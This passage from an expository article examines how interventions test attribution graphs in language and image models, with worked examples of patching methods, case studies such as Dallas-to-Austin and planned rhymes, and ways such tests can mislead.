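After the end of the range, the original model's own MLP neurons process the altered residual stream without the transcoder. The researcher measures later features by applying the transcoder's encoder to the new residual stream, and expresses each supernode's total activation as a fraction of its original value. The output probabilities come directly from the model, and Lindsey and colleagues consider them the most important evidence because measuring them doesn't depend on the transcoder.

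For the acronym, the results matched the graph. Reversing the features for each word weakened the corresponding letter features, and reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

The choice of range can determine the result. "Analytics" affects "DAG" through features at layer 13 and beyond in this 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect to level off for ranges that end before layer 13 and to shrink for longer ones, because a longer range fixes the MLP outputs through which the effect must pass. For the published tests, they ended the range at the layer that suppressed the output most, so those effects are close to the largest possible with this method.

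### Letting effects continue inside the range

Iterative patching captures knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks. The software changes the first feature, recalculates which features at the next layer are active, uses their new contributions to calculate the layer after that, and continues to the end of the range. It then puts the resulting residual stream into the original model.

However, iterative patching captures these effects as the replacement model computes them. If the replacement model has a path that the original lacks, iterative patching will follow it inside the range. Errors can also build up as the software repeatedly converts the residual stream into features and back. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

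The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses iterative patching by default, but users can instead choose constrained patching or a third method that measures only direct effects. Two researchers who both report that they "turned off a feature" may therefore have run different tests, so readers need to know which method and layers each used before comparing their results.

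### An invented chain: A, B and C

Suppose that feature A is at layer 2, B at layer 5 and C at layer 9. In the graph, B gets 3 from A and 1 from elsewhere, so its activation is 4. C gets half of B's activation plus 1 from elsewhere, so its activation is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. A has no direct edge to C.

Removing A should reduce B to 1 and C to 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5. To test this, a researcher patches layers 2 to 4 and lets the original model compute everything from layer 5 onward.

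Now suppose the original model has another component, in layer 7, that is inactive while B is strong and becomes active when B is weak. Ameisen and colleagues point out that inactive components like this could dampen the effect of a change. Here the component adds 1.2 to C, so C ends at 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7.

| Test after removing A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the graph | 1 | 1.5 |
| Constrained patching, layers 2–4, no compensation | 1 | 1.5 |
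| Constrained patching, layers 2–4, with compensation | 1 | 2.7 |
| Constrained patching, layers 2–8 | 1 | 3 |
| Iterative patching, layers 2–8 | 1 | 1.5 |

B falls to 1 in every row, which is almost automatic because the patch directly removes A's contribution to B. C is the informative measurement, but the original model determines its value only if the patching range ends before layer 5. If the range runs to layer 8, constrained patching holds the MLP outputs between B and C at their old values, so C doesn't change. Iterative patching gives 1.5 even if the original model would compensate, unless the transcoder has a feature for the compensating component.

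With compensation, C falls by 0.3 instead of the predicted 1.5. A researcher who checked only whether C fell would count this as a confirmation and miss that the effect is a fifth of the expected size.

At least two explanations are consistent with C's activation of 2.7 without A. The graph might be right about B's influence on C but have missed the compensating component. Or the connection in the original model might be much weaker, with C getting only a tenth of B's activation plus 2.6 from elsewhere, which also gives 3 normally and 2.7 without A. Strengthening A can distinguish the two explanations if the compensating component stays inactive when B is strong. Doubling A's contribution raises B to 7, so C would be 4.5 if the graph's weight is right and 3.3 if the connection is weak.

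### Replacing Texas with California

If the Dallas graph is right, changing its "Texas" path should not affect its "capital" path, and vice versa. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing features on each path. Suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model's output was not a capital.

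They then found the California features using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Producing "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than losing "Austin" would be, because many kinds of damage can make a model lose an answer, but they are unlikely to produce a specific new one. Birardi and Paulo found that changing randomly chosen features often suppressed the original answer more than changing the labelled ones did, but rarely produced the intended new answer.

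Hanna and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, with constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087. "Sacramento", which had not been among the five most likely tokens, rose to 0.303 and became the top answer.

The result supports a "Texas" step but doesn't rule out others. In a joint summary by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 also has shortcut paths that go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku has them too. The claim that the model "reasons in two steps" is therefore true of only part of the computation.

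The factor of 10 also matters, because a stronger injection might push the model towards an answer that the ordinary step would not have produced. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject features more strongly in the swaps where the new place wasn't a US state, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

Birardi and Paulo extended the test to all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states, with attention free to change. The model's answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features matched by number and layer. Choosing the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels, succeeded in 4.2%.

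For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried changing the features for the city, the state and the capital in every combination, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. The 72.8% is therefore not a success rate for the "Texas" step alone. Some successes come from amplifying features that promote the target capital directly, which is weak evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer. The same method scored 77.8% on naming a book's author from one of its characters but 18.9% on naming the painter of a picture.

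### Planned rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the rhyme for a couplet when it reached the end of the second line. They gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

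If the "rabbit" and "habit" features are a plan for the last word, changing them at the line break should change that word. The researchers suppressed both features and injected a "green" feature at each token in turn. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

A plan should also affect the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features had a path to the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model produced a transition that suited "habit". When the model rewrote the whole line, the line's structure changed to fit the new ending.

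When researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one published example, the "rabbit" injection produced a line about "a timid hare", so the features probably represent the animal's meaning as well as the particular word.

The 70% result shows that the model can write towards a word that someone else has put in place, but not how often it plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

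Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and split the claim into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word.

One experiment used 985 opening lines. At the end of each line, the features for its rhyme sound were multiplied by −3, and those for another sound were injected at 7 times their usual strength. In the larger models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme sound about 40% of the time. These models rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention, so 40% is a substantial effect.

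The test for backward planning gave a different result. For each line a model had written under the intervention, Hanna and Ameisen also took the line it would normally have written, and removed the last word from both. With the new rhyme still injected, the model completed both lines with that rhyme about equally often, so the words it had written under the intervention had not made the new rhyme easier to reach. If they had looked only at last words, they would have reported planning in these models and missed this result.

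A simpler task did give evidence for backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it can write "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at that point. Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by 5 helped models that had been choosing the wrong article. Multiplying random features by 5 didn't help.

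Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the "accountant" features act through other features or promote "an" directly, which might happen simply because the two vectors are similar. They repeated the intervention while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only the direct effect. The change was much weaker, and strengthening the "accountant" features now reduced the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features. This matches their graphs, in which the planned word activates features that promote "a" or "an".

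### The sum that came out as 91

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has two main pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One uses approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, and its 6-plus-9 feature leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues reversed each supernode in turn. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the 6-plus-9 feature and everything that depends on it, including "the sum ends in 5", but left the approximate pathway mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate features weakened that pathway and did not affect the last digits. This is good evidence that the two pathways are largely separate in the original model.

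When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the 9, it answered 91. The first answer could be explained if the approximate pathway still supplied the leading 9 and the model, without the 6, added 9 to itself, giving 18 and so a final 8. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92.

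The prediction from the graph was only that the last digit would become unreliable and the approximate size would survive, and both 98 and 91 fit it. The idea that the model doubles the remaining digit came from the first answer, and the second contradicts it. Ameisen and colleagues present both results and warn against reading much into such numbers. If they had run only the first test, doubling would have looked like a confirmed detail of the mechanism.

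Lindsey and colleagues ran a more specific successful test by replacing the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9. The 6-plus-9 feature is also active in some academic citations, where a journal's volume number and founding date determine the year of publication. In one citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. After the replacement, it predicted 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 plus 9 does. The model therefore uses the same feature outside explicit arithmetic.

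Even so, a list of such features may be an awkward description of how the model adds. The joint summary by Lindsey and colleagues cites evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations similar to trigonometric ones. Transcoders tend to break a continuous shape like this into separate features for particular combinations of inputs. The summary also compares an attribution graph to an execution trace, because the graph shows how the model handled 36 + 59 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

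## How often graph predictions hold in the original model

The interventions on "Dallas", the planned rhymes and 36 + 59 each tested a few arrows in a graph that researchers had already found interesting, so they don't show how likely the arrows in a new graph are to hold in the original model. To estimate that, researchers have to change many features, including uninteresting ones, and compare each result with the graph's prediction.

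### Influence and measured effect

Ameisen and colleagues reduce what a graph implies about two of its nodes to one number, the influence of the earlier node on the later one. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total arriving at its target, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

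$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ covers direct edges, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on.

In the invented chain of A, B and C, feature B got 3 of its 4 units of input from A, and C got 2 of its 3 units from B. The influence of A on C is therefore ¾ × ⅔ = 0.5. Removing A should also cut C's activation by half, but influence matches the share of activation lost only when every edge is positive. If C got 3 from one feature and −2 from another, the positive feature would have an influence of 0.6, yet removing it would switch C off. Influence is therefore a rough measure of importance, and researchers mainly test whether it ranks effects correctly.

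On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph from the original model, one at a time. They used constrained patching from the feature's own layer to two layers above it, and let the change affect the later layers. They recorded how much each later feature's activation changed as a fraction of its original value, then ranked the pairs of features by influence and by measured change. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

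If the data have a fairly regular shape, a correlation of 0.72 means that, of two pairs, the one with the greater influence also has the greater effect about three times out of four. Ameisen and colleagues also plotted the pairs, and few had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

The test ignores the sign of an effect, because both the influence and the measured change are absolute values. A graph in which A excites C would score just as well if A inhibited C in the original model. Part of the agreement is also automatic, because the patch removes the feature's direct contributions to nearby layers.

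Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well influence and two simpler measures predict changes in the output. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by the strength of the feature's direct edge to the output, and then the feature's activation. Following whole paths is therefore a more reliable way to judge which features matter than looking only at the most active features or only at the arrows that end at the answer.

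### Right order, wrong size

A rank correlation depends only on order, so it can be perfect even when every predicted size is wrong. Suppose a graph assigns the influences below to four pairs of features, and two models respond as shown.

| Influence in the graph | Fall in the target, model 1 | Fall in the target, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.4% |

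Both models give a Spearman correlation of 1, but a researcher who expected the first feature in model 2 to account for most of its target would be wrong by a factor of ten.

To measure the size of effects as well as their order, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. At a single token position, they altered an earlier feature, added the pattern that activates a particular feature, or added a random pattern. At each later layer, they subtracted the ordinary run's activations from the altered run's in each model, then compared the two resulting vectors.

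One layer after the change, the cosine similarity of the vectors was about 0.8. Cosine similarity compares only direction, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The normalised squared error, which also depends on length, was about 0.4. If this error is relative to the squared length of the original model's change, predicting no change would give an error of 1.

The two numbers together show roughly how well the lengths match. If the replacement model's change is $r$ times as long as the original's and their cosine similarity is $c$, the error is

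$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$, the smallest possible error is 0.36, at $r = 0.8$. An error of 0.4, which corresponds to $r = 0.6$ or $r = 1$, is close to that minimum, so one layer later the sizes of the predicted changes are about as good as their directions allow. If the replacement model's change were three times too long, the cosine similarity would still be 0.8, but the error would be 5.2, much worse than predicting no change.

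The errors compound over more layers. The predicted and actual changes drift apart gradually in direction, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the errors in size as potentially catastrophic. They suspect the frozen normalisation factors are the cause. In the original model, each layer rescales its input according to the input's size, so a change that makes the activations larger also makes the model scale them down more. The local replacement model keeps the old factors, so it doesn't correct the growth, which carries through to later layers.

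The two results are compatible. If every predicted effect at a distant layer is five times too large, those effects keep the same order, so the rank correlation hardly drops.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that larger transcoders predicted the sizes of effects less accurately over many layers, and there were signs that their predicted directions were slightly less accurate. Larger transcoders reconstruct the original's activations better, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the replacement model will respond to a change as the original does. Transcoders that cover one layer each had similar cosine similarities, so the cross-layer design probably doesn't explain these errors.

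The detailed results come from the 18-layer research model. Most of the published case studies are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction error. Graph predictions could agree better or worse with Haiku's actual behavior.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. One likely reason is that the case studies are an easier test, in which the researchers change a whole supernode, usually strongly, and check whether other supernodes and the output move in the expected direction. In principle, a graph implies a specific effect for every feature at every later layer, and on that finer scale the researchers report good predictions for only a few layers.

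### The same kind of test on image generators

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extended circuit tracing to models that generate images from text. They mainly studied FLUX.1[schnell], an open-weight model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. It keeps image and text information in separate streams that interact through attention. They trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 layers. Each graph explains the activation of one feature at one step, so no graph explains a whole image.

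For each of 86 graphs, they removed the 30 most influential features from the original model one at a time and measured the change in the other 29, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph. The rest of the network ran as usual, so attention could respond, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had frozen it.

| Model and type of feature | Graphs | Median Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 51 | 0.69 |
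| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 35 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 80 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 80 | 0.57 |

FLUX.1[dev] is a slower model in the same family as FLUX.1[schnell], and SD3.5-medium is a separate model from Stability AI. For image features, the result on FLUX.1[schnell] is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found for a language model, but the designs differ too much for an exact comparison.

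The correlation varied a lot between graphs. For image features in FLUX.1[schnell], it ranged from 0.35 to 0.90. The median is therefore a poor guide to any particular graph, and a researcher who has only the graph can't tell whether its correlation is high or low.

Mazur and colleagues also calculated the Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks. It was higher, with medians of 0.78 for image features and 0.76 for text features, because a few very influential pairs dominate it and the graphs predicted those well. Weaker pairs with the same influence could have effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. A strong path in a graph therefore deserves more trust than a faint one. The Pearson correlation doesn't test the size of effects either, since it would be the same if every effect were ten times smaller.

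The graphs ranked effects fairly well even though they were incomplete. For image features, the features in the final graph supplied only 46% of the target's input on average, and error nodes supplied 30%. In a test on 30 targets, tripling the computation for each graph raised the average correlation only from 0.66 to 0.69.

Mazur and colleagues ran the pairwise test in the original model because a test in the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced graphs for Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model that takes both images and text. They changed features, and transferred groups of features from one graph to another, to see whether the output changed as expected. They conclude that these experiments prove that the mechanisms are causal. But they ran all of them on a version of the model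 with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and they judged the outputs by inspection. The results are evidence that the graphs describe this replacement model, but Gemma itself may work differently.

### Judging the results blind

Correlations between activations don't show whether a researcher's explanation of a picture is right. For ten of their experiments, Mazur and colleagues compared ordinary images with images that FLUX.1[schnell] made under an intervention. Annotators saw the prompt, the two images and one question with a fixed set of answers, but did not know which intervention had produced the second image. They labelled 4,099 pairs. Three people labelled each pair in five of the experiments and agreed well, and one person labelled the other five.

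| Intervention | Outcome | With the intervention | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "cat" text features in steps 1 and 2 | The cat disappears | 72.2% | 0% when suppressed in steps 3 and 4 |
| Suppress features for words related to a baseball bat, such as "glove" | A bat-like shape remains, but it is no longer a baseball bat | 87.5% | 27.1% when suppressing the features for "baseball bat" |
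| Suppress "dog" features and reverse a feature that inhibits cats | The dog becomes a cat | 36.1% | 2.8% when suppressing only "dog" features, more strongly |
| Amplify features for emptiness in "a room without a cat" | The cat disappears | 12.5% | 8.75% with no intervention |

The cat result supports a pattern in the graphs, where the text stream supplied about 90% of the influence in the first step and 5% in the last. The emptiness result is close to a failure, because strengthening the model's features for "without" and "empty" barely changes the picture.

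In another experiment, images generated from prompts asking for five objects contained 5.31 on average. When Mazur and colleagues amplified the features for "five", the average rose to 6.44, further from the requested number. Amplifying "three" gave 4.33 and "seven" gave 8.05, so the averages were in the right order, but amplifying a number's features didn't reliably produce that number of objects. If the researchers had tested only "three" and "seven" and checked only whether the count rose or fell, the labels would have looked right.

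The most demanding comparison tested whether a graph finds better features than simpler methods do. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red image regions along with three other features, and varied how they chose those three. They generated images from eight prompts, with 30 random starting points each.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour appears | Object destroyed |
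|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red feature only | 56.2% | 0% |
| The red feature and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| The red feature and three from its attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour slightly more often than features chosen because they are often active with the red feature, but the difference was not statistically significant. The features in the graph therefore matter, but counting which features are active together gives nearly equally good ones.

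The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, but the 13.8% is 33 of 240 images, and 30 of those 33 came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of eight prompts, and repeating each prompt 30 times doesn't reduce that dependence. The graph's advantage in colour was larger on FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, where an AI model did all the labelling.

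A success rate can also depend on who judges the images. Mazur and colleagues had the same AI model relabel all ten experiments. It found the predicted outcome in 37.5% of the baseball-bat images, compared with 87.5% for people, because it still labeled many of the stick-like objects as clear bats. The comparison came out in the same direction, but anyone quoting the 87.5% should say that it comes from human judges.

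### A definition of planning that models can fail

Some earlier studies counted a model as planning if researchers could predict its later words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass this test without planning. Their definition requires both forward and backward planning, and interventions can show that a model doesn't meet it. The Qwen3 models mostly failed the backward test on rhyming couplets.

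The models did better at choosing between "a" and "an" before a noun such as "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which needed "an". Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions and the researchers checked them by hand. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

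Software selected the planning features by a fixed rule. A feature had to be active on the last word of the prompt and either promote the planned noun or have that noun in 5 of the 10 texts that activated it most. The rule left the researchers little room to choose features based on their results.

Removing the planning features had a clear effect only when the right article was "an". The graphs showed a similar difference. When a model correctly chose "an", more of the influence on its answer passed through these features than when it got "an" wrong. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. "A" is much more common, so a model can probably get it right without planning. More than three-quarters of the descriptions needed "a", so an average over all of them would have made the planning features look nearly useless.

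Hanna and Ameisen removed planning features only on examples the model got right and amplified them only on examples it got wrong. This choice favours the expected result, since almost any damage to the model tends to hurt an answer that is already right. Removing random features also sometimes hurt, but amplifying random features didn't help, so the amplification result is the stronger evidence.

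In the couplets, some of the larger models' graphs contained features for a word still a few words away, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while the models continued 100 children's stories, then checked whether each continuation contained the word, made sense and led up to the word naturally. The models often wrote the word without leading up to it. Few continuations met all three conditions, though the share grew with model size.

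The results also varied between tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found planning in the choice between "is" and "are" before a number, but had less success with the Spanish articles "el" and "la". A confirmed graph for one task is therefore weak evidence about a similar task, even in the same model.

### How researchers choose the published cases

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. This figure does not measure how often the graphs' predictions held in the original model.

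The researchers describe their published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and treat them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. They also tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing a case. Choosing cases after seeing the results could lead researchers to publish only the predictions that worked.

Suppose a team traces 100 prompts and gets 25 understandable graphs, and interventions support 20 of them. That is 80% of the understandable graphs and 20% of all the prompts. If the team publishes only those 20, readers see a success rate of 100%. All three percentages are accurate, but only the 80% estimates how much to trust an understandable graph that hasn't been tested. To calculate it, readers need to know how many of the understandable graphs failed when tested.

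Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. Their study therefore includes failures such as the room without a cat and a bicycle whose wheels stayed round when the prompt asked for square ones. They acknowledge that their sample is still not random, because they looked for promising features first. The 86 graphs in the pairwise test also come from these case studies, although nobody hand-picked the pairs of features within each graph.

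Selection can also happen within a single case, when researchers tune the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues ended each patching range at the layer with the greatest effect on the output, and Hanna and Ameisen found the strengths for their rhyme experiment by manual search. Some tuning is unavoidable, because an intervention may be too weak to have an effect or strong enough to break the model. In one experiment, Mazur and colleagues changed the features for "left" and "right" to move a red object to the other side of the picture. At a strength of 3, 98.8% of the images kept their composition. At 10, the object moved in 85% of images, and at 30, 59 of 80 images were degraded beyond recognition.

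A result at the best setting shows that the features can have the predicted effect, but it probably overstates how large the effect would be at a setting chosen in advance. Researchers could avoid this by tuning the layer and strength on some prompts and reporting results on others. Mazur and colleagues did part of this in the colour experiment. They fixed the features from the graph before the comparison and added five new prompts to their original three. The strawberry that the intervention destroyed every time was one of the new prompts.

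## Errors that interventions let through

An intervention can turn out exactly as an attribution graph implies even when the researcher's claim about the original model is wrong. This often happens because the test and the graph share parts. Both use the transcoder's features, and both usually use the attention patterns from a single run. A mistake in either part affects both the graph and the test, so the test can miss it, just as comparing pseudo-code with disassembly won't reveal a function missing from both because the tool never found it.

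### Agreement that follows from the arithmetic

Suppose a graph has a direct edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$. To test it, a researcher removes $s$ with constrained patching, over a range that runs from the layer of $s$ to the layer just before $t$. The patch fixes the MLP outputs in that range, apart from the change in the contribution from $s$, and the attention patterns stay frozen. If the normalisation factors stay the same too, nothing between $s$ and $t$ can react, and a fixed linear map $J$ carries the change to $t$. The input to $t$, before its threshold applies, therefore changes by

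$$\Delta h_t=\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}(a'-a)\left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}=(a'-a)\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight the researcher already used to calculate the edge. Removing $s$ sets $a'$ to 0, so the target's input changes by the edge's strength with its sign reversed. If the edge contributes 2 in the graph, removing $s$ lowers the target's input by 2 in the test.

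The recorded MLP outputs cancel when the researcher subtracts the ordinary run from the patched one, and the original model's MLP weights never enter the calculation, so even a transcoder with random weights would pass. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe direct effects as "nearly forced" to agree with the graph. The match is only approximate if the normalisation factors change, and it can fail if the range stops well before $t$, because the original model's MLP layers between the end of the range and $t$ then respond to the patch.

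If the patching range ends before the intermediate feature's layer, knock-on effects can contradict the graph, as C did in the invented chain of A, B and C. Lindsey and colleagues point out that effects beyond the range can differ from the graph because a multi-step path doesn't exist in the original model, or because a mechanism the graph missed overwhelms a direct effect.

A long list of confirmed arrows can therefore provide very little evidence. In a chain from A to B to C to D, a researcher could suppress A and check B, suppress B and check C, then suppress C and check D, and all three results could follow from the arithmetic. Suppressing A once and measuring C and D would be a better test. In the Dallas experiment, the fall in "Texas" after the researchers suppressed "Dallas" largely follows from the arithmetic if the patch covered the layers between them. The change in the model's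 answer is much stronger evidence.

### Choosing the strongest result

Ameisen and colleagues usually ended the patching range at the layer with the largest effect, which makes it easier for an irrelevant feature to look important. Suppose changing such a feature has a 10% chance, at each end layer, of disturbing the output enough to resemble a real effect. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one apparent success across 17 end layers would be 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or about 83%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 10%. Choosing the end layer in the same way for random features would give a fair comparison.

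A researcher can also compare results from the whole sweep with the curve that the graph implies. A wrong claim is more likely to produce one large value somewhere in the sweep than to match that curve.

Changing and measuring whole supernodes hides errors about individual features. Suppose a supernode has three features with activations of 5, 3 and 2, and according to the graph, an intervention should weaken all of them. If the activations become 1, 3 and 3, the total falls from 10 to 7. A diagram would show the supernode at 70% of its original strength, and the prediction would look right even though one feature didn't change and another became stronger. Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their case studies "very coarse" for this sort of reason.

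The size of the change also matters. Multiplying an activation $a$ by $M$ changes it by $(M-1)a$, while removing the feature changes it by $-a$, so multiplying by −4 is five times as large a change as removal. Ameisen and colleagues also often inject features at activations well above the ones they normally reach. Larger changes may make up for features that capture a mechanism incompletely, but a large enough change can also make an unimportant feature matter. The researcher can't divide the measured effect by five to find out what removal would have done, because the original model is not linear.

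*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of AI assistants, uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as features without imitating any of its layers. The researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's output vector to its activations, with a strength based on the feature's peak activation. They call this strength a conventional heuristic, so they draw conclusions only about the direction and consistency of an effect. They trusted an effect only if it appeared both when the model always chose its most likely token and when it sampled at random.

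### Units that the original doesn't have

Olah's absolute-value transcoder has one feature for a whole recurring input list, but the original model has no such unit. Suppose a researcher tests the feature by subtracting its contribution from the original's output. For this list, both are 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros, so the subtraction leaves only zeros. The result would be the same if the original did have the feature, so the test doesn't detect the error.

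The original does not recognise the list as a unit, but all three results still vanish together, as they would if it did. The patch changes the output vector, and any later layers would respond to that change the same way whether the original had computed the three numbers together or separately.

The transcoder can also leave out a unit that the original has. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports, from a Boolean toy model with known workings, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that produce the same behaviour, and that widely used sparsity penalties can encourage this. A feature that is already active can contribute to later layers directly, while a separate feature for the middle step would add to the penalty.

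Suppose that A leads to B and B to C in the original, but the graph has only an edge from A to C. Removing A from the original removes B and therefore C. The graph passes the test even though the researcher measured C in the original, and the false claim that the model goes from A to C in one step goes undetected. The same paper gives preliminary evidence that the problem extends to real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

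An intervention can also produce the expected output by a route that the original never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a small network that copies its input to hidden units $h_1$ and $h_3$ and keeps $h_2$ at zero. The output is $2h_2+h_3$, so $h_1$ has no effect on it. Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1, but replaces the component along the direction that weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally with its value from a run on an input of 5. This sets $h_2$ to 2 and leaves $h_3$ at 1, so the output is 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the original network never uses $h_2$ to carry the input.

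| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with $h_3$ taken from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the mixed direction taken from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output in the last row is exactly what the researcher would expect if the mixed direction carried the input. But the network carries the input through $h_3$, which the patch didn't change. The patch instead gave a nonzero value to $h_2$, which is otherwise zero for every input.

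The same study found this in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), replacing one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Replacing the layer's entire output, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%. The layer therefore does not normally produce the large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* also reports other researchers' reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

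Limiting the patch to an ordinary size doesn't prevent this error. In the small network, the two runs differ by 4 units along $h_1$, and the patch moves the state by only about 2.8. A better check is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output, here $h_1$, and see whether patching along the rest has a similar effect. In the small network this has no effect, because $h_2$ is zero in both runs.

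These experiments patched directions that researchers had chosen or learned for the purpose, so they don't show how often attribution graphs have the problem. But a transcoder feature's output vector is also a direction learned by training a separate network, and it could include a dormant part in the same way.

One successful intervention may not confirm a feature's label, even when the feature corresponds to something real. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) considers features that support an operation, such as copying, on whatever values the prompt supplies. Such a feature could promote a name in one prompt and a number in another. A test on only the first prompt would support the wrong label, "say this name".

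### Attention and inactive features

The graph for the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, "B", to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". If suppressing this feature makes "B" less likely, that confirms that the model took the letter from that option. But the result would be the same whether the model recognised 1945 as the right year, guessed, or simply preferred the middle option.

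These explanations give different reasons why the model attended to option B, and the graph has no node for those reasons. The intervention doesn't test them either, because it freezes attention.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this step. Each head in an attention layer determines how much to attend to an earlier token by comparing a vector at the current position with one at the earlier position. Kamath and colleagues broke that comparison into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. On the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads generally tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

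The researchers tested the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, then also injecting them on the tokens of A or C. They regard the results as validating it. They still couldn't trace in detail how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

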